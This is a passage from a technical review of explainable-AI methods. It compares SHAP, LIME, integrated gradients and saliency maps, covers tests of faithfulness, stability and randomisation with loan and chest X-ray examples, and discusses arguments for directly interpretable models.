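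2. Compare the baselines and the ways of removing a feature.
3. Estimate the sampling error of each method by running it again with many more samples.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

They also hold that a disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of altering inputs. This is a useful warning against treating every disagreement as a discovery about the model, but it is slightly too strong. Integrated gradients and SHAP take different paths from the same baseline, and the gap between their results for the refused applicant shows that debt and missed payments interact in the model.

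### Recent comparisons

The most direct way to compare methods is to give them tasks with known answers. Katakam tested them on three artificial datasets, each with 20 features of which only five or six mattered, and measured how well each method's ranking of the features matched the true one. Katakam used the version of SHAP for neural networks, not KernelSHAP.

| Method | Linear task | Task with interactions |
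|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Among these four, LIME came first when the true rule was linear and last by a wide margin when features acted in combination, as expected of a method that fits a linear formula. Katakam's own method, which filters out directions the model's gradients rarely take, did slightly better than all of them, with 0.71 and 0.53. Like Katakam's figures for irrelevant features, these scores measure the explanations against the rule that generated the data, not against the network.

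On real data, no method was consistently best. Katakam removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and recorded how much accuracy it lost. Integrated gradients did best on census data and LIME on credit card defaults, but the best and worst methods differed by only about 2% in each case. The test evaluates feature rankings over a whole dataset, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good at explaining why one person was refused.

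*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compares query-only methods on small decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. So that the correct explanation would be known, Delaunay instructed the models to class a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained a code word such as "velvet". One method was *leave-one-out*, which deletes one word at a time and records the drop in probability. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words when the model obeyed the rule.

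| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Either of two code words | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three code words | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Two code words together | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

The failures occur because any one of the three words is sufficient, so deleting one changes almost nothing. Missed payments would get a zero for the same reason if we removed them from the refused application and left the debt in place. LIME probably does poorly because a code word's effect shows only in copies that lack the other two, and it gives those copies much less weight than KernelSHAP does. This matters for credit and medicine, where a file often contains several sufficient reasons for the same decision.

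The result did not carry over to more natural cases. In artificial emergency notes written around real clinical signs, 55% of leave-one-out's top words came from the sentences describing those signs, compared with 50% for LIME, 48% for KernelSHAP and 33% for a random ranking. (These figures are for the three-way choice of urgency.) Delaunay suggests that leave-one-out did well because most notes contained only one or two signs, whereas Shapley values spread the credit over more words. But this test scores explanations against the signs a model ought to use. If the model also used other words, an explanation that correctly named them would score lower.

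#### Repeatability

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain one fixed random forest's income predictions for the same 120 people. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeated runs. Part of the gap may come from the settings, since KernelSHAP used about 60,000 predictions per explanation (1,500 coalitions with 40 background people) and LIME used 5,000.

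Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age range before the forest received it. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the ranges, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than it normally varies between repeated runs. The order of the features hardly changed. A lender can therefore report the order with more confidence than the exact SHAP values, at least when the only change is making one column coarser.

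#### Versions of SHAP

Anyone who chooses SHAP still has to choose a version, because the versions differ too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight that use different replacements for a missing feature, on five datasets that included real financial transactions. No version was best on every measure. Those that concentrated the credit on a few features were also more sensitive to small changes in the input. Replacing missing features with zero worked best when the test deleted features in order of importance, and replacing them with an average did poorly on stability and on concentrating the credit. None of the eight made the analysts who reviewed the cases more accurate.

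A bank can't use these scores to choose its baseline. If an applicant asks how they compare with the average customer, a zero baseline gives a different comparison, however well it scores. The tests also need a baseline, because they replace each deleted feature with some value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that this value determines which methods score best, even for a linear model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are among the best when the value is zero, but the best methods change when random noise replaces the features.

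The comparisons therefore don't support a general ranking of the methods, but they give a reason to prefer KernelSHAP to LIME when several features could each have produced the decision, and to distrust a single run of LIME.

### A procedure for choosing

The table compares the two families on practical grounds. It leaves out TreeSHAP, which belongs to neither.

| | Gradient methods | Query-only methods |
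|---|---|---|
| Examples | Plain gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | Leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP |
| Access | Weights, or a service that returns gradients | Outputs for chosen inputs |
| Models | Neural networks and other differentiable models | Any model, including trees |
| Data | Pixels, word representations, numerical columns | Table columns, words, superpixels |
| Cost of one explanation | One backward pass, or usually 20 to 300 for integrated gradients | One query per feature plus one for leave-one-out; often thousands for LIME and tens of thousands for KernelSHAP |
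| More features | Little effect on the number of passes | More queries for the same accuracy |
| Repeated runs | Identical, unless the method adds noise or samples baselines | LIME and KernelSHAP vary, unless they use every combination |

An organisation can then choose a method by following these steps in order, preferably before anyone looks at individual cases, so that nobody can pick the method with the most convenient answer.

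1. Write down the user's question. Gradients suit questions about small changes, and integrated gradients or SHAP suit questions about shares of a score. Afful (2025), in *ExplainBench*, recommends counterfactuals for people who want to change the outcome, but warns that the suggested changes may not be ones they can make. If the question is whether features act together, single attributions won't do. SHAP splits the credit equally between two code words whether either is sufficient or both are necessary, so Delaunay had to calculate a separate value for each pair of words.

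2. Choose the output and the baseline to fit that question, and record the reasons. For images, Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image.

3. Establish what access is available. If a supplier provides only scores, the choice is among query-only methods.

4. With full access, let the type of model decide. TreeSHAP is the natural choice for forests and boosted trees, and integrated gradients for neural networks. For tables, Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version of TreeSHAP by default, with a discussion of the observational one where columns are closely related, such as debt and the ratio of debt to income.

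5. Count the features. Ten features have only 1,024 combinations, so a program can calculate Shapley values against a single baseline from queries alone, without any random sampling of coalitions. Images and long texts need either gradients or larger units such as superpixels and sentences.

6. Estimate the cost. Speed seldom matters for one refused applicant, but at the speed that Katakam measured for SHAP, a million explanations would take about nine hours. The model matters even more. An explanation with 512 altered texts took Delaunay 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast decision models, and would take between 4 and 41 minutes on a language model that writes out its answers.

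7. If the method samples, repeat it with different seeds and increase the number of samples until the order of the main features stops changing. In Delaunay's test on ten texts, KernelSHAP's rankings from 128 samples had a correlation of about 0.65 with its rankings from 1,024. With 512 samples the correlation was still only about 0.83.

If a bank owns a boosted-tree model and wants to tell applicants why they scored worse than successful ones, these steps lead to interventional TreeSHAP with a background set of approved applicants. If a supplier holds the model, the bank can make the same comparison using KernelSHAP with the same background set, but this takes more computation. A hospital that owns a neural network for scans would more likely use integrated gradients with a blurred scan as the baseline. In each case, the explanation should state the comparison, such as "compared with applicants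 we approved last year", because the numbers have no definite meaning without it.

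## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

After choosing a method, a bank or hospital still has to check that the explanations reflect what the model computes. Showing a few to an expert tests only whether they are *plausible*, meaning that they look right to a person. Suppose a lender's model relied entirely on applicants' postcodes. An experienced loan officer would be satisfied with a chart that gave most of the weight to debt, and would think the correct chart, which gave all the weight to the postcode, was a mistake.

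Katakam calls it circular to judge explanations by whether experts, or other explanation methods, agree with them. An expert's agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the model works the way the expert does, which is usually what we are trying to find out.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output, so a map's appearance can be misleading. Someone who sees a bird's outline highlighted is likely to conclude that the network recognised the bird by its outline, even if an edge detector produced the picture.

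### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the map:

1. Explain an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and explain the image again.
3. Continue down the network, one layer at a time, until all the weights are random. (In a variant, only one layer is random at a time.)
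4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so if its map is the same as the trained network's, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. Another version of the test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised them. If a network trained on shuffled diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan as one trained on the true diagnoses, the map would not show how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

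Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both versions of the test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. This method sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the tester compared the maps. The bird remained visible after several groups of layers had random weights, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately. In the loan model, gradient times input for the raw sum a + b assigns 2 to the refused applicant's debt and 0.5 to their missed payments. Replacing the two weights of 1 with random weights of 0.7 and −1.2 changes these values to 1.4 and −0.6. The sign for missed payments flips, but a chart that ignores signs still shows debt well ahead, because the applicant's debt is four times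 as large as the missed payments. In the same way, multiplying random gradients by a photograph produces something that looks like the photograph.

Later research weakened the case against the methods that fail. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that if an image contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model. They built tasks where the two networks should respond to different things. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

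Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. Noisy maps score well, because two maps of pure random noise are as dissimilar as maps can be. The result also depends on the network's architecture. In one network with *skip connections*, which carry signals around a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after a layer was randomised were still clearly correlated. A faithful explanation should barely change when the model has barely changed. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of each image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

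The test is therefore useful for catching a method that ignores the model, but not for ranking methods. Its bias towards noise also matters for LIME and KernelSHAP. An unstable LIME explanation would pass just because it changes from run to run, so a tester should first measure how much the explanations vary when the model stays the same.

### Removing features

A *deletion test* removes features in order from highest attribution to lowest and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion test* starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly if the ranking is faithful. Researchers usually summarise each test by the area under the curve of recorded outputs, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

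Two related measures use only the k highest-ranked features. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's output when the program removes these features, and *sufficiency* is the drop when it keeps them and removes everything else. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. But Delaunay describes sufficiency as the probability that remains, which makes high values good, so the meaning of a high sufficiency score depends on which definition a paper uses.

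For the refused applicant, removing a feature means setting it to zero, which gives these scores:

| Order of removal | Score at the start | After one removal | After both | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments, then debt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Putting debt first is clearly better. But integrated gradients (0.8 and 0.2), SHAP (0.75 and 0.25) and LIME (0.6 and 0.1) all put debt first, so all three get the same area, 0.5. An explanation that attributed 0.51 to debt and 0.49 to missed payments would get 0.5 too. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also depend only on the order. A bank that tells applicants the size of each share can't use these tests to show that the sizes are right.

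*Infidelity* does use the sizes of the attributions. Sarpong and Commey define it as the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change when the tester alters the input. For the loan, the predicted drop is the sum of the attributions of the removed features.

| Features removed | Actual drop | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
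| Debt | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

If the tester removes one feature at a time, LIME has the lowest infidelity, at 0.01, compared with about 0.06 for integrated gradients and SHAP. If the tester removes both features together, integrated gradients and SHAP have zero infidelity and LIME has 0.09. The ranking reverses even though the model and the explanations are the same, because the measure favours the method designed for the kind of removal being tested.

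#### Unnatural inputs

Removal tests have the same weakness as LIME and KernelSHAP, because they also run the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data. When a test greys out part of a photograph, the output may drop because that part was important or because the training data had no photographs with grey patches.

*Back to the Baseline* measured how far the altured images were from natural ones. Insertion tests ranked methods fairly consistently whatever value replaced the missing pixels, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range, because the test starts with an image that contains only replacement pixels. A method can therefore score well just by making the image look normal again quickly. Deletion scores came mostly from fairly natural images, but the rankings varied widely with the replacement value.

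None of the usual replacements solved the problem. Those that removed the most information also produced the strangest images, and filling the gap with a realistic patch generated by another model didn't help enough. For most of the replacements, the network still assigned a class with high confidence to an image made up entirely of the replacement, so they can't serve as "no information".

A newer difficulty is that researchers design explanations to do well on these tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the deletion and insertion curves directly, though it acknowledges earlier evidence that the scores are sensitive to settings. A high score is weak evidence for a method built to achieve it, so the paper also reports how small a change is enough to alter the predicted class. For the refused loan, removing the debt is enough because it brings the score below the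 threshold of 0.7.

### Retraining without the features

The *remove-and-retrain* test, known as ROAR, is meant to avoid unnatural inputs. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from both the training data and the test data, trains a new model, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing the same number of features at random. Because the new model is trained on data with these gaps, the test inputs resemble its training data.

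Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a lot of computation. Katakam's comparison of five methods on two datasets, with five levels of removal and four random seeds, meant training 200 new networks.

The tester also judges the explanation by the accuracy of a new model, not the one used to refuse the applicant. Suppose a lender's data include both debt and the ratio of debt to income, and the original model uses only debt. A faithful explanation ranks debt first. But when the tester removes the debt column and trains a new model, that model can use the ratio instead and lose little accuracy, which makes the explanation look wrong. This may be one reason the test showed little difference between the methods on Katakam's real data.

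### Models with known workings

A tester who knows what a model computes does not need to infer it from altered inputs. The toy loan model is an extreme case, since anyone can read its formula. For a realistic network, the tester usually has to control the training data, and can easily confuse the rule that generated the data with the rule the network learned.

Katakam's networks learned the random noise in their training labels as well as the rule. Katakam scored only correctly classified cases, because a network may use other features when it makes a mistake. That precaution is sensible, but it leaves out wrong decisions, and people who have been wrongly refused a loan are among those who most need a faithful explanation.

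Sarpong and Commey describe a better procedure, which researchers developed for text. The tester plants a shortcut in the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether the explanation ranks the shortcut near the top. A lender could do this by copying its loan records and adding a meaningless code, mostly to the records of borrowers who defaulted. If changing the code alone changes an applicant's score, the model uses it, and a faithful explanation should show that. A method that finds one strong, isolated shortcut may still miss several weak features that act together, so the planted shortcut should resemble the fault the tester is worried about.

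### Small changes to the input

A stability test changes the input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes. The usual measure, *max-sensitivity*, is the largest change in the explanation across all inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

Two applicants each have a debt of 0.6, but one has missed payments of 0.39 and the other has 0.41. Their scores are 0.99 and 1. The plain gradient is (1, 1) for the first applicant but (0, 0) for the second, because the second is just past the cap. The integrated gradients attributions barely change, from 0.6 and 0.39 to about 0.594 and 0.406.

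The gradient is correct in both cases, since the model stops responding at the cap, but it would be hard to justify giving these applicants such different explanations. A chart that attributed 0.5 to each feature for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless. Stability is therefore a separate requirement from faithfulness, although the two don't always conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that, under certain conditions, averaging explanations over nearby inputs makes them more stable without increasing infidelity.

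Testers also need to consider deliberate changes to the input, which a test that adds only random noise could miss. Researchers have altered images slightly in ways that leave a network's prediction almost the same but substantially change its gradient-based maps.

### Evidence from medical images

Hospitals often use saliency maps to show doctors which parts of an image influenced a network's prediction, so researchers have compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight gradient-based methods on two chest X-ray datasets, one showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and the other pneumonia. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well its bright pixels matched the outlined area.

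They also scored a network trained on the outlines, as well as an "average mask" made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation data. The average mask is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about the individual X-ray.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
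| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients and highlights whole regions, was the only method that did significantly better than the average mask, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. Its maps agreed best with the radiologists yet were among the least dependent on what the network had learned, which is a good reason not to treat agreement with radiologists as a test of faithfulness.

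Guided Backpropagation passed the randomisation test in Arun and colleagues' study, although it had failed when Adebayo and colleagues tested it on a network of the same design, Inception v3. The criterion for passing may explain the difference. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the model's weights changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. The two studies also used different images and tasks, and Yona and Greenfeld later showed that such differences can change the result.

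*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference was 27% worse than the second group's. It was 29% worse when the test required only that the brightest point fall inside the outline. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% worse, which is consistent with the coarse grid Grad-CAM uses.

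The networks often made the correct diagnosis even when the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network was highly accurate, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the map in such cases misrepresents a network that uses the right part of the image or faithfully shows that the network relies on something else.

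#### When the model is at fault

In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues provide evidence that the model can be at fault. They trained networks on about 93,000 chest X-rays to recognise five conditions, then blacked out either the lungs or everything else. For every condition, networks trained on complete images did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images showing only the lungs.

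Blacked-out images are unnatural, so that result alone could be misleading. Sourget and colleagues also trained networks on images from which they had removed a whole rectangle around the lungs. Even for pneumonia, these networks achieved an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray achieved 0.60. The edges of the images therefore contain clues that a network can use. If it does, a faithful map will highlight the edges and score badly against the radiologists' outlines.

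The same check gave a different result for photographs of the eye. Networks given images without the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, scored only 0.58 at detecting the disease, compared with 0.78 for networks given only the disc. A hospital therefore has to repeat the check for its own model and images.

A tester can cover the area that the radiologist outlined and, separately, the area that the map highlights to find out whether the model or the map is wrong. If covering the outlined area leaves the score unchanged and covering the highlighted area lowers it, the map is probably faithful and the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. The opposite result suggests that the map is wrong. If neither changes the score, the image may contain several clues that are each enough to produce it.

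#### Newer benchmarks

More recent studies have applied several tests at once. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on ordinary photographs and ten sets of medical images, using three networks and six measures. The best method depended on the network, the type of image and the measure. On one network, for example, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for photographs but 7.78 for CT scans.

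Combining the measures into one rank can also hide differences that matter to a hospital. On another network, Grad-CAM tied with a smoothed version of integrated gradients, although small changes to the image altered Grad-CAM's maps nearly three times as much. Kowsar and colleagues excluded chest X-rays because the networks' predictions on them were too poor, and they scored only correctly classified images. Their results therefore don't settle the earlier disputes about X-rays or show whether maps are faithful when a network makes a mistake.

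Adding more measures doesn't solve the problem by itself. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier evidence that popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly with one another, and that the explanation method that one measure ranks best is often ranked worst by another. When measures disagree, the tester should report the disagreement and work out which measure matches the purpose of the explanation.

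### What a tester should report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. It asks for the output being explained, the baseline, the way of removing features and the number of samples, followed by at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. The weaknesses of the tests suggest some additions:

- For randomisation, report which layers were random, whether the comparison kept the signs, and how much explanations differ between repeated runs or between different inputs on the unchanged model.
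- For removal tests, show the whole curve for at least two replacement values, alongside the curve for a random order.
- For retraining, identify closely related features that could stand in for the ones removed.
- For comparisons with experts' outlines, include a fixed average mask and call the result agreement with experts, not faithfulness.
- For every test, report separate results for wrong predictions and for the groups of people the model will affect, because an average can hide explanations that fail for some of them.

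A short report on the refused loan could read: "These attributions explain why the capped score is higher than that of an applicant with no debt and no missed payments. Setting debt to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Setting missed payments to zero leaves it at 1, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. These results support ranking debt first, but they do not establish the exact share of either feature."

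## Deciding whether to use a model that can be read directly

Organisations have to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model only because the two are separate. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use *interpretable models*, which are simple enough for people to follow the calculation itself, instead of black-box models. Her two main premises are that a separate explanation of a black-box model can't be completely faithful, and that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful features. If both are true, using a black box on such data adds risk and often brings little benefit.

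### Why a separate explanation falls short

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model's calculation in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing. *The Query Channel* (2026) describes a formal version of this argument by Rao, who proved that an imitation much simpler than the original model must make errors of non-negligible size.

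An imitation can match a model's outputs and still explain them wrongly. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it gave weight to race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, the weight on race in a linear imitation could be compensating for its poor fit, even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

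This premise is a stronger objection to surrogates such as LIME, which are meant to imitate the model, than to SHAP and integrated gradients, which are not. For the refused applicant, SHAP's 0.75 for debt is exactly debt's average contribution, but it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Rudin suggests calling such numbers "summary statistics", which is more accurate than calling them "wrong".

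Even a readable formula such as min(1, a + b) doesn't determine how to divide the score between debt and missed payments. But the division matters less, because the applicant can see that the bank refuses anyone whose debt and missed payments add up to 0.7 or more.

### Reading a scoring list and an additive model

A *scoring list* gives whole-number points for a few facts and converts the total into a risk. Rudin gives this one for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years:

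| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 23-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. The same person released at 25 would get 1 point and a risk of 50%. A parole board can also see what the list leaves out, such as behaviour in prison.

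A short list is also easier to fill in correctly, and a prisoner can check five facts personally. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

An algorithm chose the facts and the points, although the list looks handmade. It searched for the whole numbers from −10 to 10 that best fitted the data, with a penalty for each fact used. A similar algorithm for if-then rules minimizes the error rate plus a constant λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

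An *additive model* can follow the data more closely. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Suppose a lender's model works in log-odds, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of default. It starts at −1, adds 1.8 for an applicant's debt and 0.4 for missed payments, and subtracts 0.2 for a long time in the same job. The total is 1, or a probability of 73%. If clearing the missed payments changed their contribution from 0.4 to −0.1, the contribution from debt would stay at 1.8, the total would fall to 0.5 and the probability would fall to 62%.

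The best-known modern version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which builds each curve from small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM's contributions explain each prediction exactly, because the model adds them to make the prediction. An EBM can also include a few pairs of features that act together, which makes it more flexible but harder to read.

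### The cost in accuracy

Rudin reports that three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This shows that courts don't need a secret tool, but it is weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones, since Rudin also thinks COMPAS is probably simple. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model that was as accurate as the black boxes, and it won a prize.

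Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which together are called the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. The argument is less convincing for very large datasets, which can reveal differences in accuracy between models that a small dataset can't distinguish.

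Newer comparisons do show a cost. TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 tables from many fields. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess that depends on how often one method beats another. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give its ratings for 99 methods, including these:

| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a network trained beforehand on other tables | 1,957 | 4.4% |
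| TabPFN-3, another such network | 1,626 | 11.7% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| EBM | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Linear model | 949 | 34.6% |

The last three rows are for models with tuned settings. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 70% of data tables, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on nearly all of them. With default settings, the EBM (1,192) scores about the same as two popular kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209), but well below a third, CatBoost (1,361).

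The gap has widened because the best black boxes have improved. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best method's error was on average 15.0% lower than a tuned EBM's, compared with 21.2% now.

These are relative differences in error. In absolute terms, *TabTune* (2025) reports that pretrained networks are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Two points would mean 2,000 fewer wrong decisions in every 100,000, which is a serious benefit to the people concerned. But a lender can't assume it would gain this much, since TabPFN-3's lead over boosted trees on loan defaults was narrow.

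Whether a directly readable model is accurate enough depends largely on how strongly the features interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination, but remain competitive on small tables. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) aims to narrow this gap by using a pretrained network to choose which interactions an additive model should include. The network helps build the model but doesn't make the decisions.

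*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. EBMs did best overall. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, most of the other methods had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a table didn't predict which method would do best. A lender therefore has to try several. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, a lender loses by choosing a readable model.

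All these benchmarks keep the data fixed, which Rudin considers unrealistic. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

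### What one explanation reveals about a model

Rudin argues mainly from examples. Günther and colleagues set out to prove a related conjecture, that a model with useful local post-hoc explanations for every case must already be simple.

One definition of a "useful" explanation starts with someone who knows what kind of model the lender uses and what score one applicant received. Many models fit these facts. An explanation is *informative* if the models that also fit the explanation form a less complex set. "Your score was 1" is faithful to the model but not informative, because the applicant already knew it. An explanation that rules out a few models is also uninformative if the rest could still do almost anything.

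They measure the complexity of a set by how well its models can fit pure noise. Take n random cases and toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose scores agree best with the labels. The *Rademacher complexity* is the average agreement over many repetitions:

R(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the label of case i. (Strictly, the maximum is the least upper bound.) A set that can match any labels has a high complexity. A set with only one model has a complexity of zero, because that model's scores are as likely to disagree with the coins as to agree.

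Suppose a score between −1 and 1 depends only on debt. An applicant has a score of 0, and the explanation is a gradient of 0.6. To see what this reveals about someone with one more unit of debt, we can calculate the complexity, which for a single test case is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores still possible.

| Known in advance about the model | Possible scores before the explanation | Possible scores after | Complexity before | Complexity after |
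|---|---|---|---|---|
| A straight line with a slope from −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| A curve with a slope from −1 to 1 that changes by at most 0.5 per unit of debt | −1 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.84 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Any differentiable function | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the gradient gives no information about the second person, because the curve can bend away right after the first person. Limiting the slope without limiting how fast it changes doesn't help, for the same reason.

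SHAP can have this problem too, even though it uses scores from much further away. One applicant's SHAP values depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of cases that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put those cases in tiny groups of their own, then keep the applicant's SHAP values the same while giving everyone else almost any scores. A tree of depth 3 can't do this because it has at most eight groups, so SHAP becomes informative given enough test cases.

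The same negative result applies to additive models if their curves can be arbitrarily jagged. SHAP correctly gives each feature's contribution to the applicant's score, but people can't infer the rest of each curve from those contributions. The advantage of an additive model is therefore that its owner can publish the curves, so people can read the whole model and not just one explanation.

Suppose the bank says that a debt of 0.1 would have led to approval. This is useful to an applicant who can reach exactly that debt, but someone who reaches 0.09 or 0.11 has no assurance of getting the loan. For a large class of models, the explanation counts as uninformative because it gives the decision at only one point. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that counterfactual explanations remain uninformative about continuous functions unless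 they come with some guarantee of stability.

The theorems also give only a yes-or-no answer, and Günther and colleagues leave open how smooth a model must be for its explanations to help in practice. A bank's actual model may be quite smooth, but the applicant can't rely on this until someone has shown it.

### How far the replies go

#### Images and text

Scoring lists don't work on pixels, so for images Rudin proposes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network might identify a sparrow by matching its head and throat to typical examples and adding up the weighted similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. However, ordinary neural network layers calculate the similarities, so a person can follow the final sum but not why two patches are rated as similar.

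In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) replies to Rudin that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes instead that the language model extract facts from a document and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities, which does the reasoning. A benefits claimant could then dispute a particular fact, such as their employment status, or a particular link in the diagram. The design has not been tested, and Leonelli describes translating text into variables as an unsolved problem.

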